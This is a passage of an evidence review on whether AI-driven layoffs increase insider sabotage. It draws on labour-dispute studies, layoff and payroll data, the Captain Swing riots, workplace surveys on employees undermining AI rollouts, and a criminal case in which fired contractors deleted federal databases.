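Part of that gap existed before the dispute, since Decatur tyres made in 1993 already had about twice the claims rate of the others. After allowing for the plant's record in normal years, the number of tyres and their age, Krueger and Mas estimated that the claims rate for the dispute years was 4.4 times the expected rate. The tyres also did worse in laboratory tests at fixed speeds, loads and temperatures, so hot weather and careless drivers don't explain the difference.

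If untrained replacements had caused the problem, defects would have been highest when the plant relied on them most. Monthly data instead showed peaks at two other times. The first came in early 1994, around the time the company demanded concessions, but before the strike, the hiring of replacements and the move to 12-hour shifts. The second came in late 1995 and early 1996, when large numbers of returning strikers worked beside the people who had taken their jobs. According to the steelworkers' union, supervisors gave the returning strikers the hardest jobs on the worst machines and fired them for small infractions.

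At both peaks, workers with a grievance were inside the plant making tyres. For much of the time between the peaks, most of Decatur's union members were on strike. This suggests that the riskiest time for an employer planning job cuts may be after staff learn of the cuts and before they leave, when they have both a motive and access. The crime studies would miss this period because they measure crime from the time a person loses the job.

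Krueger and Mas can't show that anyone sabotaged a tyre. Workers at Decatur did much of the job by hand and had a lot of discretion over how carefully to wrap the steel belts or how good the rubber had to be. A worker who deliberately wrapped a belt badly and one who had stopped caring would have produced the same tyre. Firestone and Ford ran tests but did not identify any single fault that could have pointed to a deliberate method.

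There were also innocent explanations for some of the defects. One worker testified that he had to pierce blisters in the tyre walls with a small spike, despite his protests. Others said that production targets left too little time for quality. Fatigue from the new shifts may have added to the problem later in the dispute.

Krueger and Mas could study this case only because so many tyres failed that Congress and the courts forced the release of the records. Many other bitter disputes may have had no effect on quality, and those would have gone unstudied. Krueger and Mas advise caution in applying the result elsewhere. They do establish that a dispute over pay and conditions coincided with serious harm to a company's products, and that much of that harm came from people who still worked there.

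### Pay cuts, explanations and fairness

*Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (1990), by the American management researcher Jerald Greenberg, was a more controlled test of grievances at work. A manufacturing company that had lost some large contracts cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two of its plants. At one plant, managers explained the reasons at length, showed the figures and said they were sorry. At the other, they held a short meeting and explained very little. Pay at a third plant stayed the same.

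Greenberg used missing stock to estimate theft. Theft rose at both plants where pay fell, but more at the one with the curt announcement. It fell again when the company restored full pay. Workers at the two plants had lost the same share of their income, so the way managers treated them appears to explain why theft rose more at one.

There was only one plant in each condition, so other differences between the plants could have contributed. Theft also differs from sabotage, because a worker who takes home a drill after a pay cut may feel he is collecting what he is owed and have no wish to harm the company. Still, this is one of the few studies in which researchers compared workers who had the same loss but were treated differently, then measured a deliberate offence against the employer.

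Later experiments have mostly measured effort. Kube, Maréchal and Puppe, in *Do Wage Cuts Damage Work Morale?* (2013), hired people for a temporary job and paid some of them less than they had expected. Those workers produced over 20% less, while an equal pay rise did not raise output. In a field experiment published in 2020, Heinz and colleagues set up a call centre and dismissed about a fifth of the staff. The productivity of the remaining workers fell by about 12%, although their own pay and jobs were unaffected. This is the closest experimental evidence on people who keep their jobs after a layoff, and it suggests that they react to how the employer treats their colleagues. However, working more slowly is very different from destroying data, and an experiment to measure whether workers would destroy data would be unethical.

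Researchers call this subject organisational justice, meaning how fair people think their employer is. They distinguish between the fairness of the outcome, such as who loses pay, the fairness of the procedure that led to it, and whether managers announce it honestly and respectfully. At Greenberg's two plants, the outcome was the same but managers announced it differently. The fired information chief whom Shaw and Sellers described also blamed his later hacking on the security staff's rudeness. Firestone demanded sacrifices just after a profitable year, when workers had good reason to think it could afford not to.

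If people retaliate because they feel unfairly treated, money may not prevent it. Unemployment benefits seem to reduce crime in Brazil because people who can pay their bills have less need to steal. A well-paid engineer with a year's severance pay doesn't need to steal, but he may still be furious that the company dismissed him by email after he trained his replacement. Employers who want to prevent sabotage would then have to think about how they make and announce cuts, as well as how much severance they pay. That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because nobody has tested whether a better explanation reduces sabotage specifically. A person with a long-standing grudge may also not believe any explanation.

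### Do layoffs cause data breaches?

*The Impacts of Layoffs Announcement on Cybersecurity Breaches* (Tran, Do and colleagues, 2024) presents four hypotheses about how people might react to layoff announcements, and how a company's reputation for social responsibility might soften the reaction. It is a short conference paper from a team led by researchers at Binghamton University. In 2024, several outlets reported that the researchers had linked layoffs to cyberattacks, including The University Network, which used the headline *Mass Layoffs Linked to Increased Data Breaches, Research Finds*.

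Binghamton University's *Are mass layoffs and data breaches connected?* describes the link as a theory, which is more cautious than many of the headlines were. The theory is that layoffs create stressed and resentful employees, who are then more likely to behave in ways that expose the company to a breach. It also holds that news of layoffs could make a company look badly led or short of money, and so attract politically motivated hackers who never worked there.

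Thi Tran, who led the work, was less careful in an interview for Business Insider's *A recent study suggests companies are vulnerable to cyberattacks after layoffs* (2024). He said the research suggested attacks would become more likely and more severe after a layoff announcement. But when asked what he would study next, he said he wanted to collect the dates of layoffs and breaches and "try to see if there is any association." The headlines therefore announced the result of a test he had not yet run. IT Brew's *Binghamton team looks for correlation between layoffs and data loss* (2024) correctly reported that the team would spend much of the next school year testing its ideas.

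No published study appears to have run the test since. It would be hard to do, because a company that lays people off usually has other problems. Harold Rivas, the security chief of the cybersecurity company Trellix, told IT Brew that risk goes up as budgets go down. A firm in trouble may cut its security team, postpone updates and move work to cheaper suppliers while it lays off staff. If breaches then rose, the cause could be weaker defences rather than angry former employees.

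A convincing test would compare firms that announced layoffs with similar firms that faced the same financial pressure but announced none. It would separate breaches by former staff from breaches by outsiders, and date each attack from when it began, since a company may not discover an attack for months. It would also need to cover sabotage that exposes no data, which public breach records mostly leave out.

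Until someone does that, the number of layoffs can be used to set a rough upper limit on how often laid-off workers attack their former employers. IT Brew cites counts by the tracking site Layoffs.fyi of about 165,000 technology workers laid off in 2022, 264,000 in 2023 and more than 130,000 by August 2024, or roughly 560,000 in all. If one in a hundred of them had attacked a former employer, there would have been about 5,600 attacks in under three years, nearly twice the number of insider incidents of every kind that CERT collected in two decades. Many attacks never reach a court or a newspaper, but thousands of extra ones are unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If the true figure were one in ten thousand, there would have been only 56 attacks, and even a doubling of that rate could easily have gone unnoticed.

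## How many jobs is AI displacing, and do those workers have privileged access?

If losing a job makes a small share of people more likely to harm an employer, the extra risk from AI depends on how many people it puts out of work and what systems they can access. The most quoted count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. According to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026), American employers named AI as a reason for 142,393 of the job cuts they announced between January and November 2026. That is 21% of all announced cuts and 160% more than in the same months of 2025, but fewer than one in a thousand American workers.

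### How Challenger counts, and why the figures jump

Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the layoffs that companies announce, using mass-layoff data from state labour departments (CME Group, 2026). It records the reason the employer gave, and nobody checks whether that reason is true. In its *June 2026 Challenger Report* (2026), the cuts listed under each reason add up exactly to the total, so each cut is counted under only one reason, even if the employer gave several. Some of the cuts are early retirements.

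| 2026 | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% |
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August and September | 96,162 | 7,423 | 8% |
| October | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

The AI figure for March is from Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*. The July to September rows are the differences between Challenger's running totals, including those reported in Green (2026), *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*.

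AI's share of cuts fell from a third to 3% in three months and then returned to 28%. Steady displacement by AI would not cause such swings, which mostly reflect when a few large employers made announcements. In November, Procter & Gamble, a consumer-goods company based in Ohio, said that by 2030 it would cut between 20% and 30% of its product-supply jobs, partly because of AI. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) counted 16,807 cuts at consumer-goods companies that month and 15,790 in Ohio. Procter & Gamble's plan probably accounts for most of both figures, and for much of the AI total as well. If so, Challenger counted in a single month job losses that will take up to four years, some of which may never happen.

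### Are companies blaming AI for ordinary cuts?

Many economists think some companies overstate AI's role in layoffs. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, suspects that some use AI to present layoffs as good news, because investors would rather hear about new technology than about past over-hiring, Fortune (2026) reported. Carl-Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at Oxford, told the Financial Times that he had seen no compelling evidence that these firms were automating much work. The same article, republished by The Irish Times (2026), includes the Financial Times's own check on share prices. Fewer than half of the AI-related announcements led to a rise the next day, and over the following 30 trading days the companies did almost 10% worse than the Nasdaq index. So citing AI does not reliably please investors, though executives may still expect it to.

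Challenger's AI category also includes some cuts that are not AI displacement as defined here, which requires an employer to use AI to do the work. When the software company Atlassian cut 1,600 jobs in March 2026, it said the savings would help fund its investment in AI, which doesn't necessarily mean that AI took over those workers' tasks.

The count can also miss real displacement. If an employer uses AI instead of replacing people who leave, it announces no job cuts. Other employers may describe cuts they made because of AI as "restructuring", the reason given for 54,661 cuts in the first half of 2026.

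### What payroll records show

Payroll records don't depend on what employers choose to announce. The main study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses data from ADP, a payroll company, on between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. The three Stanford economists sorted occupations into five equal groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by a language model, and compared employment across the groups since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

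The study found no widespread displacement. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, against 6% overall. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the two most exposed fifths is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three. When the study first appeared in 2025, ADP Research named software development and customer support as examples of the affected occupations.

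The cause of the gap is still uncertain. Exposed and less exposed occupations were already diverging before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations halved, from 18 percentage points to 9. That could mean something else is hurting young graduates, or that AI is best at the kind of work people learn at college. National surveys also show a smaller gap than the ADP data. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a monthly household survey and detected no change, relative to older workers, in how often young people without jobs moved into the most exposed occupations. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out a change of about 30% in either direction.

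The employment gap between young workers in more and less exposed jobs opened because employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, not because they dismissed more of them. Since 2022, young workers in the most exposed occupations have become less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop is no smaller than among young workers in the least exposed ones. People a company never hired are not insiders, so most of the AI effect in these records creates no new saboteurs. Privileged access also tends to go to experienced staff, whose employment shows no comparable gap. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite work by Hyman and others that found suggestive signs of higher layoff rates among exposed graduates in California.

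### How many of them have privileged access

Challenger sorts cuts by industry, state and reason, but not by occupation, so its figures can't show how many of those affected were system administrators, programmers or security staff. National employment figures help set a range. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 330,000 network and system administrators, 145,000 database administrators and architects, and 180,000 information security analysts in 2024, together about 0.4% of the workforce. Roughly 2 million more people, a little over 1%, write or test software.

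If the 142,393 AI cuts fell evenly across all occupations, only about 600 would affect administrators, database staff or security analysts. The real number is probably higher, because technology companies announced more cuts in 2026 than any other industry. A high estimate is about 47,000 people, which assumes that technology companies made all the AI cuts and that a third of the people they cut had privileged access.

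Even the high estimate implies few extra attacks. At the highest base rate in the range, 600 malicious acts per million people a year, 47,000 people would commit about 28 a year without layoffs. If job loss raised that by 23%, as it did for crime in Brazil, it would add six or seven. Technical staff probably attack more often than average, since they made up most of the known saboteurs. If they attacked at ten times the average rate, job loss would add about 65. Some of these attacks could be as expensive as the $3 million logic bomb.

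Programmers are the technical staff whose work AI can most clearly do. Chandar (2026) listed seven examples of the most exposed jobs in slides for the California Senate, including computer programmers and web developers but no administrators. Programmers can still do serious harm because they can change code that a whole company runs.

Several large layoffs in 2026 hit companies with many employees who have privileged access. Oracle, whose databases hold other companies' records, cut 21,000 jobs as it increased its investment in AI, The Irish Times reported. Block, the payments company behind Cash App, cut 4,000 in February, and its co-founder Jack Dorsey said that a much smaller team using the company's own tools could do more. Totals like these include more than engineers. Autodesk, which makes design software, cut 1,000 jobs in January while moving money into AI, and most of them were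 in sales.

Job titles are also an imperfect guide to access. A customer-support agent who can reset passwords or change customers' accounts has privileged access by the definition used here, and support is among the jobs companies are most eager to automate. Salesforce, a business-software company, cut 4,000 support positions in September 2025.

Contractors are even harder to count. If a company replaces an outsourced help desk with AI, it may announce no layoffs, and the outsourcing firm may report its cuts as the loss of a contract. Challenger recorded 38,755 cuts due to lost contracts in the first half of 2026, and AI may have indirectly caused some of them. Displaced contractors may have had administrator rights on a client's systems, and closing their accounts depends on both companies.

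### Dismissed staff, worried staff and staff who train their replacements

People who have already lost their jobs are the easiest group to count, and their employers can close their accounts. How long they stay out of work matters, because crime rose in Brazil after unemployment benefits ran out. No study appears to have measured how long people displaced by AI take to find new work, so the evidence is indirect.

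Most of the evidence suggests that laid-off workers take longer to find a new job than they did a few years ago. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that both hiring and departures have fallen since 2022, so fewer people lose their jobs but those who do find fewer openings. The investment company Vanguard, quoted in The Spokesman-Review, said that other industries quickly hired the technology workers laid off in 2022, and that the cuts of autumn 2025 were a bigger risk because hiring was low. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, though forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment was still only 4%.

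Job prospects also differ by age. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the more exposed occupations has grown by about 10% since late 2022, so an experienced administrator probably has a better chance of finding work than a young programmer. Experienced workers may still find it hard. A strategist who had spent more than a decade at Oracle told the Financial Times that the market was flooded with candidates.

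Far more people fear losing their jobs to AI than have lost them to it. A survey by the consultancy Mercer, cited by Quartz, found that the share of employees concerned about losing a job to AI rose from 28% in 2024 to 40% in its 2026 report. A more widely quoted figure, that 71% of Americans are worried, comes from a question about whether AI would put too many people out of work permanently, as Fortune described it. Someone can believe that while feeling safe in their own job.

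American and European executives surveyed predicted that AI would reduce their headcount by only 0.7% over three years, a much smaller loss than employees fear. Most of the worried workers will therefore probably keep their jobs, and they will keep their access while they worry. At Procter & Gamble, product-supply staff could spend up to four years knowing that at least a fifth of them will go. Firestone's defects also peaked while aggrieved workers were still in the plant.

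Some of these people also have to help build or document whatever will replace them. The Oracle strategist said the company had pressured staff to use AI, and that "they were using us to train something" that would take over their work. She is in a legal dispute with Oracle, which did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. Nobody publishes a count of workers in her position. The task gives them unusual power, because an administrator who documents a system for its next operator must keep full access and write down how everything works, including which parts break easily and which procedures only he knows. He can leave something out, and his employer may not find the gap until he has gone. Engineers at companies that build AI are in a similar position when the tools they develop can do part of their own work.

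## Does being replaced by AI create a stronger motive than other job loss?

A network engineer who loses his job because the company's biggest customer went bankrupt may find nobody at the company to blame. If the company dismisses him because an AI agent can run the network, he knows what replaced him. The company also gains, because it still gets the work done without paying his wage. His skills may lose value everywhere at once, since competitors can buy the same AI. If he helped train the system, as the Oracle strategist said she had, he may feel that the company used his knowledge against him.

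The motive could also be weaker. A company that replaces a whole department isn't accusing anyone in it of wrongdoing, as it does when it fires someone for misconduct. Workers can also spread the blame beyond their employer to the company that built the system, the competitors that automated first or the investors who wanted savings. And an employer that can afford to invest heavily in AI may be able to pay good severance. In Brazil, money reduced crime after job loss, at least for a while.

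A worker's motive depends more on why he believes he lost his job than on the true reason. An employer that blames AI for ordinary cuts, as many economists suspect some do, could create a grievance about being replaced by AI without automating anything.

*Psychological Reactions to Human versus Robotic Job Replacement* (Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni, 2019) reports experiments in which people preferred other workers to be replaced by humans rather than robots, but preferred robots when they considered losing their own jobs. Being replaced by a robot threatened their self-worth less than being replaced by a person, but they saw it as a bigger threat to their economic future. If wounded pride drives sabotage, as it does for the fictional administrator in the MERIT model who sees a rival promoted over him, then AI displacement may be the weaker motive. If despair about the future drives it, AI displacement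 may be the stronger one. The experiments can't show which of these drives sabotage, because no participant had the chance to damage anything.

The complaint that employers profit at workers' expense has some support. *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a study of 321 occupations by the investment firm Apollo Global Management. After 2023, real wages in the occupations that use AI most grew 6.7 percentage points less than in other occupations, while employment did not change significantly. The lowest-paid quarter of workers fell behind by 10.7%, but there was no significant effect on the best-paid quarter. System administrators and programmers are mostly well paid, so the people with the most reason to feel cheated over pay are probably not the ones who could do the most damage.

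### The Captain Swing riots

In 1830, English farm labourers began burning property and smashing threshing machines, often in the name of a fictional "Captain Swing". Labourers had threshed by hand to separate grain from its husks, and the work could supply up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered machine let one worker do the work of about five. By 1832 there had been more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties, including arson, looting and attacks on the authorities. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. The army put down the unrest, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

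In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) studied how far the machines caused the riots. They located machines through farming surveys of the period and 549 newspaper advertisements, mostly for farms that came with one or from manufacturers listing their customers. Across 9,674 parishes, riots broke out in 13.6% of those with no recorded machine and 26.1% of those with one.

That comparison could mislead in two ways. Farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines, which would hide some of the effect. Or something else, such as local poverty, may have led to both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type as an instrument, meaning something that affected whether a parish got machines but could not have affected riots in any other way. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew more wheat on light soils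 than on heavy clay. A parish with heavy soil was thus less likely to have machines, for reasons unrelated to how angry its labourers were.

Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many riots and recorded machines as parishes with no heavy soil. Light-soil parishes had not been noticeably more rebellious before 1830, and they had similar population density, poor relief and share of land under cereals. So the machines were probably a cause of the riots, although light-soil parishes could have differed in some way that wasn't recorded.

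The size of the effect is less certain. In the simple comparison, each extra recorded machine went with about 0.4 more riots in a parish, but the soil method gives about 6.5. Part of the gap arises because the records missed most machines. Rioters attacked machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those had advertised one, so each recorded machine may stand for about nine real ones. If so, the soil method implies about 0.7 riots per actual machine, which is still a large effect, since the average parish had only 0.3 riots.

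The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in the half of parishes nearer to manufacturing towns, where labourers could more easily find other jobs. It was also weaker where landowners had enclosed less of the common land on which labourers had kept animals. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive, because the soil method became too imprecise when they split the parishes into groups. The results fit the Colombian finding that layoffs raised arrests less among people with better job prospects. If the same pattern holds for AI, a laid-off administrator who can find another job in a month is probably less dangerous than one whose whole occupation is shrinking.

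The riots show that workers may turn violent when machines take their work. But Caprettini and Voth had no comparison group of labourers who lost the same income for another reason, so we can't tell from the riots whether machines anger people more than other causes of job loss. Labourers also had many other reasons to be angry in 1830, including a poor harvest.

### How a riot differs from secret sabotage

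Riots need many participants. Swing riots were more common in densely populated parishes and near Elham, the Kent village where they began, which suggests that labourers joined partly because their neighbours had. An insider who deletes a database usually acts alone, without a crowd to hide in.

People who attack openly can also make a demand. Farmers knew why labourers had smashed their machines and could respond by going back to hand threshing. A secret saboteur can't make a demand without risking exposure, so sabotage is a poor way for him to bargain, though it can satisfy a wish for revenge or delay a project.

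Labourers could also reach a machine in a barn without anyone's permission, whereas an insider needs access that his employer can remove, so many angry people may produce very few saboteurs. The closest thing to insider sabotage in the Swing records is arson, which one person could commit at night. But Caprettini and Voth counted arson together with the other incidents, so their results don't show whether machines led to more solitary attacks.

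The target of sabotage has also changed. A labourer who smashed a threshing machine destroyed expensive equipment that the farmer had to replace. An office worker usually can't damage the AI model itself, because the employer rents it and it runs on another company's servers. The worker can more easily damage the data and documents the model relies on, or make its work look bad.

### Experiments on robots, AI and misconduct

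Modern research on automation anxiety mostly measures fear and rudeness. *The Rise of Robots Increases Job Insecurity and Maladaptive Workplace Behaviors*, by Yam, Tang and colleagues, reports several studies from different countries. Among 185 American metropolitan areas, people in those with more industrial robots searched more for recruitment websites, even though unemployment was no higher there. In Singapore, 343 working parents of university students each read one of three articles. Those who read about robots in business rated their job insecurity at 3.64 on a five-point scale, against 3.12 for those who read about robots in general or about something else. The first group was also more likely to choose a careers service when offered a choice of online services.

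The third study came closest to measuring misconduct. For ten working days, 118 engineers at an Indian car manufacturer filled in questionnaires before work, at midday and at the end of the day. On days when they worked more with robots, they felt less secure in their jobs, and on days when they felt less secure, they reported more burnout and incivility, such as putting a colleague down.

The effect on behaviour was small, however. The extra rudeness that came through insecurity was outweighed by a separate link between robot use and less rudeness, so engineers were slightly more polite overall on days when they used robots more. Yam and colleagues also measured rudeness to coworkers, which is very different from damage to an employer. They chose to study physical robots because they expected people to find them more threatening than software, and the AI that now replaces programmers and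 support staff is software.

A newer review, *Navigating the Digital Storm* (Liang and Wong, 2026), also covers software. It combined 96 samples totalling 43,104 people. In 14 of those samples, with 5,196 people, employees who were more afraid that technology would replace them showed more "resistance behaviour". The correlation was 0.38, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Liang and Wong's category of resistance includes harmful conduct towards the organisation and breaches of security policy, but also reluctance to change, hiding knowledge from colleagues, and "prohibitive voice", which means speaking up about practices that could do harm. An employee who warns that a new AI tool is unsafe therefore counts as resisting, as does one who breaks security rules. Most of the underlying studies also measured fear and behaviour at the same time. Hostile employees might report more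 of both, so the correlation doesn't show that fear caused the behaviour.

Across seven other samples in the review, fear of replacement by technology had no consistent relationship with attitudes to the employer. The average correlation was close to zero, but the plausible range ran from strongly negative to strongly positive. This gives slight support to the argument that people don't necessarily blame the employer. Fear and resistance were more closely linked in occupations that AI could more easily take over, which suggests that resistance may grow as the threat gets nearer. However, that result also comes from only seven samples and was barely statistically significant.

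Liang and Wong also suggest a motive that other kinds of job loss seldom create. They argue that some employees may deliberately disrupt technical procedures to show that the organisation can't do without them. A worker whose employer is testing an AI system might keep his job if the test fails, whereas damaging the company's systems can't bring back a lost contract. His motive would be self-protection more than revenge, and it would be strongest while he still had access. He would also have good reason to stay calm and friendly, unlike the angry, recently fired men in the case files. The evidence for this motive is thin, but it is probably the best reason to treat AI displacement differently from other job loss.

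Working with AI may also lead to misconduct when people's jobs aren't threatened. Meng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Employee–Artificial Intelligence (AI) Collaboration on Counterproductive Work Behaviors (CWBs)*, asked 167 people to respond to scenarios in which an employee worked with AI to varying degrees. More work with AI led to more loneliness, which was associated with emotional fatigue, and that fatigue was associated with more misconduct. Support from a manager reduced the loneliness. Because the participants were responding to scenarios, the experiment is weak evidence about what people would really do.

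### The 29% who say they sabotage AI

The most widely quoted figure on AI and sabotage comes from Writer (2026), a company that sells AI agents to businesses. Writer and the research firm Workplace Intelligence surveyed 1,200 employees and 1,200 executives in the United States and Europe between December 2025 and January 2026. Of the employees, 29% admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy, including 44% of those in Generation Z.

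The examples in the company's announcement are entering company information into public AI tools, using unapproved tools, and refusing to use AI. ITPro's *How to prevent employees from sabotaging AI rollouts* adds opting out of training and ignoring company guidelines, and Workplace Insight's *Workers sabotage AI rollout as mistrust in the tech grows, survey finds* adds pretending to use the tools. Reporters disagree about one of the acts. Angelo (2026), in *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job*, describes employees deliberately producing poor work to make AI look ineffective, while Futurism describes them using poor AI output without correcting it, which could just be laziness.

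The announcement doesn't give a share for each act, but the previous year's survey does, according to Virtualization Review's *Enterprise AI Survey Shows Divisions, Tension & Sabotage* (2025). In that survey, 31% of employees admitted to sabotage.

| Act | Share of employees, 2025 | Is it deliberate harm to the employer? |
|---|---|---|
| Entering company information into an unapproved AI tool | 27% | Rarely; it risks a leak, but convenience is the likelier reason |
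| Using AI tools the employer does not permit | 20% | Rarely |
| Knowing of an AI security leak and not reporting it | 16% | Only if the employee wanted the leak to do damage |
| Tampering with performance metrics to make AI look worse | About 10% | Yes |
| Deliberately producing low-quality output | About 10% | Yes |
| Refusing to use AI tools or output, or refusing AI training | About 10% | No; the employee refuses openly |

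Writer's 10% figure for workers who tampered with metrics, produced poor output, refused the tools or refused the training could apply to each act or to all of them combined. Either way, the most common acts are the least like sabotage. An employee who pastes a contract into an unapproved chatbot to summarize it, for example, is using AI more than his employer wants.

Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) contains a similar puzzle. It reports that 35% of employees had entered proprietary information into public AI tools, but 29% admitted to sabotage. At least 6% of employees had therefore done something that Writer gives as an example of sabotage without admitting to sabotage. Their answers probably depended on how they saw their own intentions or on how the survey worded the question.

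Angelo reports that fear for their jobs was the most common reason the admitted saboteurs gave, but only 30% gave it, while 28% had concerns about the security of AI, 26% felt that AI reduced their creativity or value, and 26% blamed a badly executed strategy. The shares total more than 100%, so some people must have given more than one reason. Since 29% of employees admitted sabotage, the 30% figure implies that about 9% of all employees had undermined AI at work partly because they feared for their jobs. If the same 30% applied to the one in ten who tampered with metrics or did poor work on purpose, the figure would be about 3%.

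Even 3% is about fifty times the highest estimated base rate for malicious insider acts, which is 600 per million people a year. Writer's respondents must mostly be describing acts that no employer would record as a security incident. A bad score for an AI tool can waste a company's money, but the company can run the evaluation again.

The employees in the sample were all in non-technical jobs, so it also leaves out the people who matter most for insider sabotage. Writer's *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026) lists equal shares from human resources, finance, legal, marketing, sales and a department it calls "CS", but no IT staff. Respondents also had to be using generative AI at work already, so the survey missed anyone who refused to use it.

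The figures show no surge between 2025 and 2026. The overall share fell from 31% to 29%, a difference that chance could easily produce. EMARKETER's *Gen Z workers undermine, sabotage company AI plans* compares 44% of Generation Z in 2026 with 41% in 2025. But Virtualization Review quotes Writer as giving the 41% for Millennials and Generation Z together, so the two figures may describe different groups.

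Writer has a commercial reason to define sabotage broadly, because it sells companies an approved AI platform and managers who worry about unapproved tools are potential customers. TechCentral, a South African technology news site, made this point and added that employees may see what managers call sabotage as caution, since AI tools still make mistakes and can expose sensitive data. Dean Furman, who trains South African companies to use AI, told the site about a quieter kind of resistance. Staff who can now do a two-day task in 20 minutes may hide this from their managers because they think it makes them look less valuable.

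Lichtenberg reports on a separate survey of 1,005 American workers, which the company Software Finder ran in June 2026. Half described themselves as actively resisting new AI tools, and 45% gave fear of becoming replaceable as a reason for holding back. The survey also found that 13% admitted to pretending to use AI while doing the task by hand, which deceives the employer but doesn't damage the company's systems or data.

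### What TELUS Health reported

In September 2026 a second company appeared to confirm Writer's finding. Jamie MacLennan, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of TELUS Health, a workplace health provider, said in a Sydney talk that its research was detecting "a significant number of staff who are actively sabotaging their company's AI strategy". Human Resources Director's article on the talk, *Staff sabotaging AI rollouts over job security fears* (2026), gives no percentage, sample size or list of acts.

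MacLennan's wording is almost the same as Writer's, and the report of the talk doesn't rule out that he was drawing on Writer's survey. TELUS Health's own published research offers little help. *The Mental Health Index* (2026), its survey of 3,000 people in Canada, covers whether employers encourage AI, how often people use it and whether it makes them more efficient, but has no question on sabotage. The talk is therefore weak support for Writer's numbers.

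He blamed the way employers talk about AI, particularly to younger staff, who hear that it will take their jobs. This explanation is more interesting than his evidence. If he is right, a company could provoke resistance among people whose jobs were never at risk. This fits the Singapore experiment, in which one article about robots made people feel less secure.

### Refusing to train a replacement

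Workers who must teach an AI system to do their job can resist by leaving things out, just as an administrator can when documenting a system for its next operator. Researchers call this knowledge hiding and have studied it mostly among colleagues, such as an engineer who pretends not to know how a machine works when a coworker asks.

*How AI Awareness Impacts Employee Adaptive Performance* describes earlier research in which employees who saw AI as a threat to their jobs were more inclined to hide knowledge. *When robot knocks, knowledge locks* suggests that people who feel their prospects are shrinking hold on to what they know because it is one of the few things that still makes them valuable. The same would apply to a support agent whose employer asks her to write down every trick she uses so that a chatbot can learn them.

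Whether such hiding amounts to sabotage depends on what she does. If she forgets to mention a rare fault, she has made an honest mistake. If she leaves it out on purpose, she has withheld something her employer paid for, though the gap looks the same. If she writes false instructions, she has deliberately corrupted the company's data, which is clearly sabotage. Surveys that measure only "hiding knowledge" can't separate these cases or establish how often the missing knowledge caused damage.

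A criminal case would be better evidence because investigators would have examined the files, but it might not settle whether AI displacement was the motive. Prosecutors generally have to prove that a defendant meant to do the damage, but they don't have to prove why. Saboteurs also tend to have several complaints at once. A programmer who corrupts his handover notes after a bad review, a smaller bonus and the news that an AI agent will take over his work could truthfully give any of the three as his reason.

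## How much more damage can one insider do with AI?

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more a person can achieve with AI than with other available tools. For an insider, those tools include search engines, manuals, published attack code and help from colleagues. Uplift could raise both the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does, which are two of the four quantities that determine the harm.

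Two recent attacks in which the insider used AI are well enough described to judge what would probably have happened without it.

### The twins who deleted 96 government databases

Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twin brothers from Virginia, worked for Opexus, a Washington company that sells software to more than 45 US federal agencies and hosts some of their data. Both had pleaded guilty in 2015 to wire fraud and to conspiring to break into government computers. Opexus hired them in 2023 and 2024, more than eight years after the pleas, and its background checks went back seven years, according to CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*.

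The brothers were abusing their access before they had any grievance about losing their jobs. On 1 February 2025, Muneeb asked Sohaib for the password of a person who had filed a complaint with the federal agency that handles job discrimination. Sohaib looked it up in the agency's database, and someone then used it to get into that person's email.

Opexus fired both men in an online meeting on 18 February, after it learned of Sohaib's conviction, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*. AI played no part in that decision.

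The Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives a timeline of what happened next. At about 4:50 p.m., during the meeting, Opexus disabled Sohaib's account and cut off his remote connection, but left Muneeb's connection open. Sohaib tried to log in five minutes later and failed. At 4:56 Muneeb opened a government database, blocked other users from changing it, and deleted it. By 5:52 he had deleted about 96 databases, or one every 35 seconds on average. Many held records of public requests for government documents, and others held sensitive investigative files.

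At 4:59, a minute after deleting a Department of Homeland Security database, Muneeb asked an AI tool how to clear the logs that record such actions. At 5:44 he asked a similar question about another set of logs. Prosecutors also allege that the brothers used the tool whenever they did not know a database command they needed, but the only two questions prosecutors list are about logs. That evening Muneeb copied about 1,800 files from his work laptop, and three days later an accomplice wiped both brothers' laptops.

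Opexus told CyberScoop that it had helped its customers restore their data, but The Record's *Virginia brothers charged with hacking, deleting federal databases holding FOIA info* cites a Bloomberg report that some agencies permanently lost every public-records request from 14 to 18 February, and that another lost a month of them.

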